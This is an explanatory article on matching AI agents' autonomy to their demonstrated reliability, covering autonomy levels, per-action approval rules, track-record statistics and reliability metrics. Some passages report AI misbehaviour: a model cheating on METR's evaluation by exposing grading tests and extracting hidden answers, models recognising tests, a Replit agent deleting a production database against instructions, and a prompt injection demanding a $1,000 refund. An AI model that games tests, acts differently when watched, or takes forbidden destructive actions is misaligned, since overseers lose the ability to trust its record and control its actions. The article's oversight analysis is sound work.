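# Trust calibration for AI agents: when to raise autonomy, when to lower it, and when to start again after a model update

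## What does it mean to trust an AI agent with autonomy?

Trust calibration for AI agents means matching the autonomy people grant an agent to its reliability. An AI agent is an AI model, together with the software around it, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. Because an agent takes actions as well as answering questions, someone has to decide beforehand what it may do alone, what it may do only with a person's approval, and what it may only recommend. With too much autonomy, an agent's mistakes reach customers and bank accounts before anyone has looked at them, but restricting it too tightly leaves people doing the work they bought it to do.

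The problem of how far to trust a machine is older than AI agents. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, encountered it in autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. AI agents add a complication because a developer can replace an agent's model overnight, after which it is no longer quite the agent that people came to trust.

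### The agent and its parts

Definitions of an agent differ more in wording than in substance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes agents as compound software systems that include one or more AI models and take actions within an environment. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the model, the tools and the instructions as an agent's three components. Everything apart from the model is the scaffold, which includes the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that runs them. Some papers use the word "harness" instead, including *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which applies it to the software that provides the control loop and executes the tools.

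A model version is a specific trained model as its developer released it. The next version may have almost the same name but behave differently. An agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the scaffold, so a new tool or a reworded instruction can change the agent's reliability even when the model stays the same.

OpenAI's guide describes refund approval as a suitable job for an agent because it requires judgement and involves exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. Suppose an online shop runs a refund agent with tools to read orders and delivery records, write to customers, issue refunds and delete customer accounts. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked, attaches a photograph and asks for a refund.

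### Five roles for the person in charge

An autonomy level is how much an agent may do before a person must approve. Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

At Level 1 the shop's employee is the operator. She opens the claim, decides what to check and when, and asks the agent for help. It finds the order, summarises the returns policy and suggests a reply, but nothing leaves the shop unless she invokes or approves it. Feng and colleagues think this level suits work where errors have serious consequences and where someone must answer for the result.

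At Level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan (check the order, look at the photograph, apply the policy, pay, write to the customer) and she edits it. She might look at the photograph herself and leave the rest to the agent. They work in parallel and share a view of progress, and she can take over any step at any time.

At Level 3, where the employee is a consultant, she may lose that right to take over. The agent plans and carries out most of the case, and asks her for knowledge or preferences it lacks. If the customer has returned four items this year, for example, the agent might ask how the shop wants to treat such customers. She can pause the work, but she makes changes by instructing the agent.

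At Level 4, with the employee as approver, the agent stops only when it cannot continue or when it reaches an action that needs her consent. The shop can set the conditions beforehand, such as requiring a person to approve any refund above $100. The agent then refunds the kettle without her, but for a $900 laptop it shows her a decision it has already made, which she can accept or reject. Feng and colleagues warn that people who approve all day may stop reading what they approve, and that the agent has to recognise consequential actions itself where the shop has not listed them in advance.

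An employee at Level 5 is an observer. The agent settles every claim. She can read the activity log, but her only control is an emergency switch that turns off the whole agent, so she cannot correct an individual refund in progress. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments where actions have no outside consequences, and for tasks so complex that human intervention makes the result worse.

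The model and the tools stayed the same through all five levels. This illustrates the main claim of Feng and colleagues, that designers decide how much autonomy an agent has and a more capable agent need not be a more autonomous one. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean an agent's capacity to carry out intended actions. Removing the refund agent's payment tool lowers its agency, whereas keeping the tool but requiring a signature lowers its autonomy.

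Other scales divide autonomy differently. An OECD scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, has four degrees based on whether a person must approve an action, may step in to stop it, or has no part in it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines levels from A0, where the agent only observes, to A4, where it can delegate authority to other agents. The important boundary is between A2, where every consequential action needs approval, and A3, where the agent carries out such actions alone within set bounds. On this scale, the shop's Level 4 agent is at A2 for laptops and A3 for kettles, a difference that a single number for the whole agent hides.

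### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "we trust the agent" can mean that people think well of it, that they let it act, or that it performs well, and any of these can be true without the others.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine do things, and an autonomy level is a setting that specifies how much it is allowed to do. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent and refers to how well it performs the task in question.

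Lee and See distinguish the attitude of trust from the behaviour of relying on a machine, because other factors also affect behaviour. Operators may trust a machine but not use it because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. An employee with three hundred refunds in her queue may doubt the agent's judgement but approve everything anyway. Someone who looked only at her approvals would wrongly conclude that she trusts it.

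Lee and See divide the information that people can use to form beliefs about a machine into performance, process and purpose. For the refund agent, performance is the share of claims it settles correctly. Process is how it settles them, such as whether it looks up the order before paying. Purpose is what its designers built it to do, which may not have included handling organised fraud. According to the research they review, trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile.

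Trustworthiness, unlike trust, can be measured without asking anyone's opinion. Feng and colleagues propose a procedure called assisted evaluation. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help from a user. If it misses a chosen success rate, they repeat the tasks with user approvals, then with consultation, and so on down the autonomy levels until it reaches that rate. The agent's autonomy level is the highest one at which it succeeds. The procedure has no results so far, and passing the test tasks would not show how the refund agent copes with customers who lie to it.

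Trust can exceed what a system can do, which Lee and See call overtrust, or fall short of it, which they call distrust and other authors call undertrust. Overtrusting an agent means granting it more autonomy than its reliability warrants, and undertrusting it means granting less. Parasuraman and Riley had already named the resulting behaviours in a 1997 paper on how people use automation. Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as failures to monitor the machine and as biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of a machine that would have helped, and they say false alarms commonly cause it.

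Lee and See give cases of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day before it ran aground. Pilots who trusted their autopilot let it crash an Airbus A320. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit of automation.

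Undertrust can do harm too. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, points out that a distrustful driver may keep the wheel when the car would drive more safely. For the shop, undertrust costs wages and keeps honest customers waiting. These problems recur daily and are easy to see. Overtrust leads the shop to pay the wrong people, which is harder to notice because the shop has by then removed the checks that would have revealed it.

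### Why autonomy goes to kinds of action

The refund agent may be excellent at finding orders and poor at judging photographs. Lee and See call trust that follows such differences functionally specific, in contrast to trust in the whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered designers a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent. For agents, people grant autonomy separately for each kind of action, or action class, such as reading, sending, paying or deleting.

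This is partly because the agent is better at some tasks than others, and partly because some errors do more harm than others. The second reason would hold even if the agent were equally good at everything. *Defining AI Agents*, following earlier work by Rabanser and colleagues, defines risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays 2% of claims and the shop never gets the money back. The expected loss is $1.20 on a $60 kettle and $18 on a $900 laptop. Having an employee check a claim for three minutes, at $30 an hour, costs $1.50. If the check catches every error, it is worth making for claims above $75, which includes the laptop but not the kettle. If the error rate drops to 0.5%, that threshold rises to $300. The calculation is crude, because reviewers miss some errors and the error rate will not stay at 2% once dishonest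 customers find out what causes the wrong payments.

Reversibility matters as much as size. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which lists five properties that should cap the automation of an action, ranks it first, on the ground that an error people can undo becomes merely a cost. The other four are:

- the severity of the harm if the action is wrong
- the time available for a decision, compared with the time a competent person needs to review it
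- whether some check exists that is independent of the model
- whether an adversary can shape what the agent reads

Refunds do badly on the last criterion. OpenAI's guide illustrates the danger with a customer message that tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and pay out $1,000.

According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), whether an action can be undone depends on the tool and how practical it is to roll back, not on who authorised it. Approving a mistaken refund, for example, doesn't make the money easier to recover. Approval can stop a mistake before it happens, so it is most valuable for actions that can't be undone. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) accordingly asks organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

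One set of first levels for the refund agent, before the shop knows much about it, might look like this:

| Action class | Can the shop undo it? | Harm if wrong | First level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Nothing to undo, unless data leaks | Usually small | Acts alone, with later audit |
| Draft a reply | Yes, until someone sends it | None yet | Acts alone, with later audit |
| Send a reply | No | A false promise to a customer | Acts after approval |
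| Pay a refund | Seldom | The sum paid | Acts after approval |
| Delete an account | Only from a backup | Lost records | Advises only |

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) states the same idea in a general form. The agent may carry out an action a on its own only if the probability that a meets every condition of the agent's mandate meets a threshold α(R(a)), where R(a) is the action's severity. This threshold never falls as severity rises. People then approve the rule once instead of approving each action. The agent must ask at the boundary of the rule and escalate or abstain beyond it.

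Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. This suggests that requiring approval only for irreversible actions would seldom interrupt an agent. But Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where work is comparatively easy to undo. An agent that writes to customers and sends them money would have to stop far more often.

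### Two meanings of calibration

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and a machine's capabilities, so trust calibration is a property of the people who grant autonomy. Their second measure, resolution, is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A manager has poor resolution if they give the same autonomy to an agent that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time, because the second makes a tenth as many mistakes.

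Confidence calibration is a property of the agent. It is the agreement between the agent's stated chance of success and how often it succeeds. If the refund agent reports 90% confidence on 200 claims and settles 180 of them correctly, its confidence is well calibrated; if it settles 140, it is overconfident. (Formal measures come later.)

Neither kind of calibration guarantees the other. If an agent reports 90% confidence but succeeds 70% of the time, a manager who knows this and sets its autonomy accordingly has well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated agent. An agent that reports 70% confidence and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but few shops would let it pay refunds without human review. Its confidence estimates are still useful, because the shop can use them to send doubtful cases to a person.

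### Two decisions

The first decision is when to raise or lower an agent's autonomy for a given class of action. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) models increases in autonomy on the staged development of self-driving cars and holds that people should reduce oversight only after measurable improvement. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise calls for stronger justification as autonomy increases. Neither principle specifies how many refunds the agent must get right before the shop lets it pay them alone, or what kind of mistake should end that permission.

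When the model or the scaffold changes, the second decision is whether to return the agent to the autonomy it had before it had any track record or let some of the earned trust carry over. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change of model, prompts, tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it, though perhaps by a quicker route if the change is minor. It is very tempting to skip that step. IMDA, quoted in Computer Weekly, describes automation bias as the tendency to over-trust a system "that has performed reliably in the past". After an update, the shop's new version has the payment tool, even though the old version earned the record of reliable refunds.

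## How much does a clean record prove?

An agent's track record is the set of checked outcomes from its past runs in one action class, where a run is one task from start to finish. Suppose an employee has checked twelve refunds proposed by the shop's refund agent, and all twelve were correct. The observed failure rate is zero. This doesn't prove that the agent never fails, but it is less obvious what the shop can conclude from it.

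### Three divided by n

If the agent fails with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs, it completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a long clean streak unlikely, so the streak is evidence against high values of p. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set the probability of the streak to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

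Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the feared side effect. For twelve runs without an error, the bound is 22%. An agent that gets 22% of its refunds wrong still has about a 5% chance of getting twelve right in a row.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this shortcut to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes ten times as many clean runs, or 3,000.

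A 95% upper bound on the failure rate means that an agent worse than the bound would produce such a streak less than one time in twenty. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the failure rate lies below the bound. If a shop tries out twenty agents that each fail on 22% of claims, it should expect one of them to finish its first twelve without a mistake, and it will probably promote that agent.

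Carter and Woolson also use the formula in reverse, to plan how many cases a trial needs. Up to 31% of patients on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients on that dose also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

The shop can do the same with its own costs. Checking a claim costs $1.50, so refunding a $60 kettle without checking breaks even at a failure rate of 2.5%. For a $900 laptop, the break-even rate is about 0.17%. The agent needs 119 clean kettle refunds and about 1,800 clean laptop refunds to bring the 95% bound below those rates.

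### Updating the record run by run

The formula above works only while the record contains no failures, but a Bayesian calculation can account for them. It starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the success rates the agent might have, and updates that distribution after each run. The usual prior is a Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β). Beta(1, 1) treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each success adds one to α, each failure adds one to β, and the expected success rate is α/(α + β).

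Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, based a rating for online traders on this rule. In their example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give Beta(8, 2), with an expected success rate of 80%. This is lower than the raw share of 87.5% because the prior adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which makes a difference with so few observations.

Suppose the refund agent has handled 50 claims and got 48 right. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the shop arrives at Beta(49, 3), with an expected success rate of 94%. There is still a 5% chance that the failure rate exceeds about 12%. After 500 claims with 480 right, the share of correct refunds is the same. The expected success rate rises only to 96%, but the corresponding limit on the failure rate drops to just under 6%.

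A rule for granting autonomy must therefore account for the amount of evidence as well as the average. In *Earned Autonomy*, Schachter, a developer, describes a system that does this for his own agents. It keeps a separate Beta distribution for each agent in each category of task. An agent may act alone once its expected success rate is at least 0.85 and its uncertainty, defined as 2/(n + 2) for n observations, is at most 0.15. Twelve approvals in a row, without edits, satisfy both conditions. Yet twelve clean runs are compatible with failure on a fifth of all tasks, so the thresholds are much looser than they look. A second check, based on the stakes, can hold back a risky action, but the only test Schachter offers of the whole system is his own experience with it.

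The choice of prior matters most when the record is short and clean. After twelve clean runs, a Beta(1, 1) prior gives an expected failure rate of 7.1%, while Beta(½, ½), another common way to express ignorance, gives 3.8%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to such supposedly neutral priors partly because they can lead to conflicting advice. They prefer a prior based on what the assessor actually knows.

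They also warn that cautious figures can lead to worse decisions when they are used in later calculations, as happened with the shop. It arrived at 119 kettle refunds by treating the upper bound as the agent's real failure rate. But the average loss depends on the expected failure rate, which under a Beta(1, 1) prior is 1/(n + 2) after n clean runs. That rate falls to 2.5% after 38 runs, so a shop that waited for 119 would pay for 81 checks that cost more than they saved. For laptops, the number of runs needed drops from about 1,800 to 598. The expected rate is the better guide when losses are small and recur often enough to average out, while the upper bound makes more sense when the shop could not survive being wrong about the agent.

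### What forgetting costs

So far, a refund from last year has counted as much as one from yesterday. If the agent's behaviour drifts, old successes can hide new failures. Jøsang and Ismail handle this with a forgetting factor r between 0 and 1. Before adding each new outcome, the system multiplies the old counts of successes and failures by r. When r = 1, all outcomes count equally, and when r = 0, only the latest counts.

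*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives an example with a decay factor of r = 0.5. When a failure follows five successes, the ordinary Beta calculation lowers the expected success rate from 86% to 75%. With forgetting, the rate falls from 75% to just under 50%. It responds this quickly only because forgetting had left so little evidence in the record.

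More data cannot make up for this loss of evidence. The latest run has weight 1, the one before it r, the one before that r², and so on, so the total weight never exceeds 1/(1 − r). For r = 0.9, the limit is equivalent to ten runs at full weight. ElSalamouny and colleagues put it at eight, but their own formula gives ten. The table shows the effect of this limit for an agent that never fails, starting with a Beta(1, 1) prior.

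| Forgetting factor | Most runs the record can be worth | Lowest 95% bound on the failure rate | Runs until an outcome loses half its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 24% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.9% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 693 |

If each refund counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, an agent with ten thousand perfect refunds looks little better than one with ten. With a factor of 0.999, a long clean record can support a strong claim about the agent's reliability, but the shop may process hundreds of bad refunds before they outweigh the earlier successes.

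ElSalamouny and colleagues found no principled way in the literature to choose the factor. One proposal sets r = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of runs over which behaviour stays steady, but it includes no method for estimating m. They calculated the prediction error for a system that moves among four hidden states with success rates of 100%, 70%, 30% and 0%. Remembering everything gave the best predictions when the system hardly ever changed state, and also when it changed constantly, because the long-run average was then the best available guess. Forgetting helps in between, when an agent behaves one way for a long time and then another.

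Schachter applies his decay factor of 0.95 a day only to categories that have been idle for a week. He credits it with catching a decline in one agent's emails within two weeks of a model update. But the rule would not affect a category in regular use, so the rejections, which he counts double, may have contributed more to catching the decline. Gradually discounting old results is also an imprecise way to handle a change with a known date, and whether an earlier version's record should count at all is a separate question.

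### Rare and severe actions

For some actions, even a 0.1% failure rate is far too high. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines whether testing could ever show that software is reliable enough for the most dangerous jobs. One requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

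Their argument begins with the best result a test can have, a period of t₀ hours with no failure. If the assessor brings no prior knowledge, the probability that the software will run for a further t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After a thousand hours without failure, we can therefore give even odds that the system will run for another thousand without failure. To give even odds on a billion hours, someone would first have to watch the system run that long without failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

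The same reasoning applies to separate runs. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the probability that the next m runs are clean after n clean runs is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300 clean refunds, the chance that the next 300 will all be right is just over 50%. If the shop then lets the agent pay 3,000 refunds a month, the chance that the first month has no errors is 9%.

An assessor with good reasons for confidence could start from a more favourable prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how favourable it would have to be. Suppose the requirement is a median of a million hours to failure and the test lasted a thousand. Under one prior that would suffice, the assessor believes before any testing that the software has a 46% chance of surviving a million hours. The other priors they examine require even greater initial confidence. The test then adds almost nothing, so the confidence has to come from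 other evidence. They consider the developer's past successes, mathematical proofs and good engineering practice, and conclude that these only modestly raise the level of reliability anyone can demonstrate.

The shop has a similar problem with account deletion, though on a smaller scale. To be 95% sure that the agent wrongly deletes fewer than one account in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 clean deletions, which would take 250 years at ten deletions a month.

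An agent, unlike an aircraft, can rehearse. The shop could copy its database and have the agent delete 30,000 accounts there in a few days. This helps with moderate reliability targets, but it only produces evidence about the agent's reliability on the copy. Littlewood and Strigini insist that reliability always means reliability in a particular environment, and they knew of no method for converting a figure for one environment into a figure for another.

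The shop also can't simply add a second agent to check the first. Two agents that each err once in a hundred would let through one error in 10,000 only if their errors were independent. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, separate teams wrote programs for the same job, and combining the programs improved reliability much less than it would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. Two agents built on the same model would presumably share even more of their mistakes.

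Littlewood and Strigini instead suggest designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record, and separate safety mechanisms had to make up the difference. The shop could keep deleted accounts recoverable for a month and set its payment system to refuse refunds above a fixed sum. The agent's record would then have to support only a modest claim about its reliability, and a few hundred runs can be enough for that.

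### Failures that come together

All these calculations assume that runs are independent, like coin tosses, but an agent's runs have a lot in common. If the model misreads one clause of the returns policy, it will mishandle every claim that depends on that clause. Similarly, once a customer finds a message that makes the agent pay, the agent will receive that message again.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens when the assessor is not sure about independence. They describe the software by two numbers, its failure rate p and the probability c that one failure follows directly on another. The probability of n clean runs is then

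(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − c)p/(1 − p))^(n − 1)

When c equals p, the runs are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − p)^n. When c is 1, it reduces to 1 − p for every n, so 300 clean runs prove no more than one. Values in between also weaken the evidence. An agent that fails on 1% of claims has a 5% chance of a clean streak of 300 if its failures are independent, but a 73% chance if they come in clusters averaging ten, so that c is 0.9.

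Salako and Zhao then apply the model to the safety system of a nuclear power plant, with a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. They imagine assessors who think there is a 5% chance that test outcomes are positively correlated, and work out the lowest confidence in the target that is consistent with those beliefs. As clean tests accumulate, that confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, while an assessor who assumes that test outcomes are independent would approach certainty that the system meets the target.

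More good results can weaken the case because the longer a streak runs, the harder it is to explain as luck. Eventually a problem with the testing becomes the better explanation, such as tests that are too easy or a checker that misses failures. This is a worst case, not a forecast, and it no longer applies if the assessor can rule out positive correlation. It still gives the shop a reason to investigate a suspiciously perfect record before acting on it.

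The correlation can't be measured from a clean record, because there are no failures to compare. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* covers three dental trials in which children received repeated treatments and none had a related adverse event. The analysis therefore had to assume three values for the correlation within each child (0, 0.5 and 1) and report a bound for each. The shop could do the same. If its 300 clean refunds came in 30 batches of ten similar claims, a standard correction for clustering makes them equivalent to 300, 55 or 30 independent runs for the same three correlations. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1%, about 5% or almost 10%, and the shop has to use its knowledge of the claims to decide which bound to believe.

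### Records from another job

Giving an agent more autonomy usually changes the work it does. While employees approve every refund, they may handle the awkward claims themselves. Once the agent pays on its own, it gets those claims too, along with claims from customers who have learned what it accepts. Suppose 290 of the 300 clean refunds were for kettles and ten were for laptops. The failure rate for laptops could then be as high as 26%. Drug regulators face the same issue with groups of patients, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three applies to each subgroup separately, based on its size.

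The record also depends on how well people check the agent's work. If the employee notices only half of the agent's mistakes, the failure rate after 300 refunds that look clean could still be as high as 2%, instead of 1%. Schachter found that some of his agents had reached the highest level of autonomy with drafts that people were rewriting before they pressed "approve". He now measures how much of the text the person changed and gives less credit for heavily edited work. He considers this the most useful feature of his system. An agent's false reports about its own work can make the record unreliable in the same way.

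A clean record under supervision also proves less if the agent behaves differently when it detects a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, observed "substantial situational awareness" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment, but gave no rate.

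A model can recognise a test without behaving better in it, and neither finding shows that a refund agent would start to cheat once the employee stopped looking. But the statistics assume that supervised and unsupervised runs come from the same process, and a model's ability to recognise tests is a reason to doubt that. The shop can rely less on this assumption by auditing a random sample of payments after the agent has made them. If it audits 5% of 3,000 refunds a month and finds no errors, it has 150 clean unsupervised runs and an upper bound of 2% on the error rate.

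### What counts as a success

The definition of success can matter more than the number of runs. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines as the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold.

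METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but it also removed all the data for several of the most important long tasks, and the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gave an estimate of more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its judgement that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the general trend in AI capabilities.

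The refund agent could produce the same kind of ambiguity without any hacking. If the shop counts a claim as a success when the customer doesn't complain, an agent that pays every claim, including fraudulent ones, will have an excellent record. If success means that the refund followed the policy, someone has to check the claim against the policy. This takes more work and yields fewer checked runs, but the smaller record is better evidence of the agent's reliability than a large one based on the absence of complaints.

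METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice, because more dangerous tendencies would then probably have come to light too. If future models show far fewer faults of this kind, METR says it could become more concerned, because the models may have learned to evade detection.

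## Which behaviours, besides success, are evidence for more autonomy?

A track record shows only whether each run succeeded, which leaves out much of what a supervisor can see. A shop could have good reason to treat two refund agents differently even if their success rates are identical. One might fail only on claims with photographs, while the other fails on claims at random. Or one might do exactly what the shop asked, while the other also deletes customer notes that nobody mentioned.

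### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues studied how safety-critical industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car making assess their machines. They found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They divided these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
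|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether those runs use the same kinds of action |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether they take the actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost, time and tool use are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
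| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool interfaces change, relative to normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes receive higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
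| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and cancellations, so it is close to the refund agent's work. The study used only the 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks that earlier researchers had verified, because the other 24 contained errors.

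The researchers ran each agent five times on every task and turned off deliberate randomness where the model's provider allowed it. Another model then rewrote each instruction in five ways, adding the typos and abbreviations a hurried customer might use. In further runs, the researchers made tools fail and changed field names and date formats.

The overall score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose far more slowly than accuracy over those two years. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, so the same models might score higher or lower with another.

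### Same success rate, different agents

To calculate outcome consistency, let p be the share of an agent's runs on one task that succeed. The score is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

A task that always succeeds contributes 1, and so does a task that always fails. A task that succeeds half the time contributes 0.

Take two refund agents that both succeed on 90% of runs. The first always fails the same tenth of its tasks, so p is 1 for nine tasks in ten and 0 for the rest. Every task contributes 1, so the agent scores 1.0. The second fails at random, so p is 0.9 for every task and the agent scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64.

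If the first agent's failures are all claims with photographs, the shop can send those to an employee and let the agent settle the rest alone. The second agent gets one refund in ten wrong across all kinds of claims, so the shop can't separate out its failures this way. Only the first agent can be given autonomy on the claims it handles well. The score has to be read alongside the success rate, because an agent that fails every task also scores 1.0.

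Five runs per task give only a rough estimate. Chance alone would raise the second agent's expected score from 0.64 to 0.71. By the 95% bound used for clean records, an agent that gets one kind of claim right five times out of five could still have a failure rate as high as 45% on it. A few runs on each of many tasks are enough to compare models, but not to clear an agent for one kind of claim.

The difference between the two agents is clearer when they attempt each task several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. The second agent has a pass@8 of almost 100% but a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 43%. The first agent scores 90% on both. An evaluation that gives agents several tries and keeps the best one therefore scores the erratic agent higher. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, that agent would need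 to succeed on 98.7% of single runs.

These figures describe repeated attempts at the same task. If eight different claims arrive at random, both agents have a 43% chance of settling all of them correctly. The consistent agent is more useful only after someone has identified the claims it fails and stopped assigning them to it.

Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models, including the newest. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task and don't always use the same one. Agents repeated the same kinds of action more consistently than the same sequence, which matters if the refund agent is supposed to check a purchase before it pays. The researchers removed deliberate randomness, which probably made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

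### Broken tools and reworded requests

Most models lost little accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed, but the fault test was mild. It introduced faults into 20% of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, the test software retried each faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of all calls would have failed permanently. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the environment cover only a small part of what deployed agents encounter.

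Rewording caused more trouble. Most of the leading models handled it on τ-bench, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA. A customer-service task allows few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on the open web it can lead an agent to search for something different. The shop could run this test cheaply by rewording a hundred old claims and counting how many decisions change, since customers with the same problem should get the same decision however they word or spell their claims.

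It also matters whether an agent still obeys a prohibition when the wording changes. In 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that testing the agent with reworded instructions would have shown whether it would obey the prohibition, but they say this in hindsight and did not test that agent.

### Why safety stays out of the average

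For the safety metrics on τ-bench, a model searched the full record of each run for unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and policy exceptions that a customer had talked the agent into. Recent models broke these rules much less often than older ones. Most violations were low or moderate in severity. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which matters here because the refund agent's main job is to issue correct refunds.

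The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get a high safety score, and strong consistency could offset the small loss in its overall score. Instead, they treat safety as a hard constraint that any decline violates.

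Reporting the score separately only partly solves the problem, because the score is an average. An agent with a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with a minor violation in 4%. The shop would do better to count the violations at each level of severity. It would also need many more tasks, because even 130 clean runs (26 tasks, five times each) could not rule out a severe violation in 2% of cases.

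### Would a better model make all this unnecessary?

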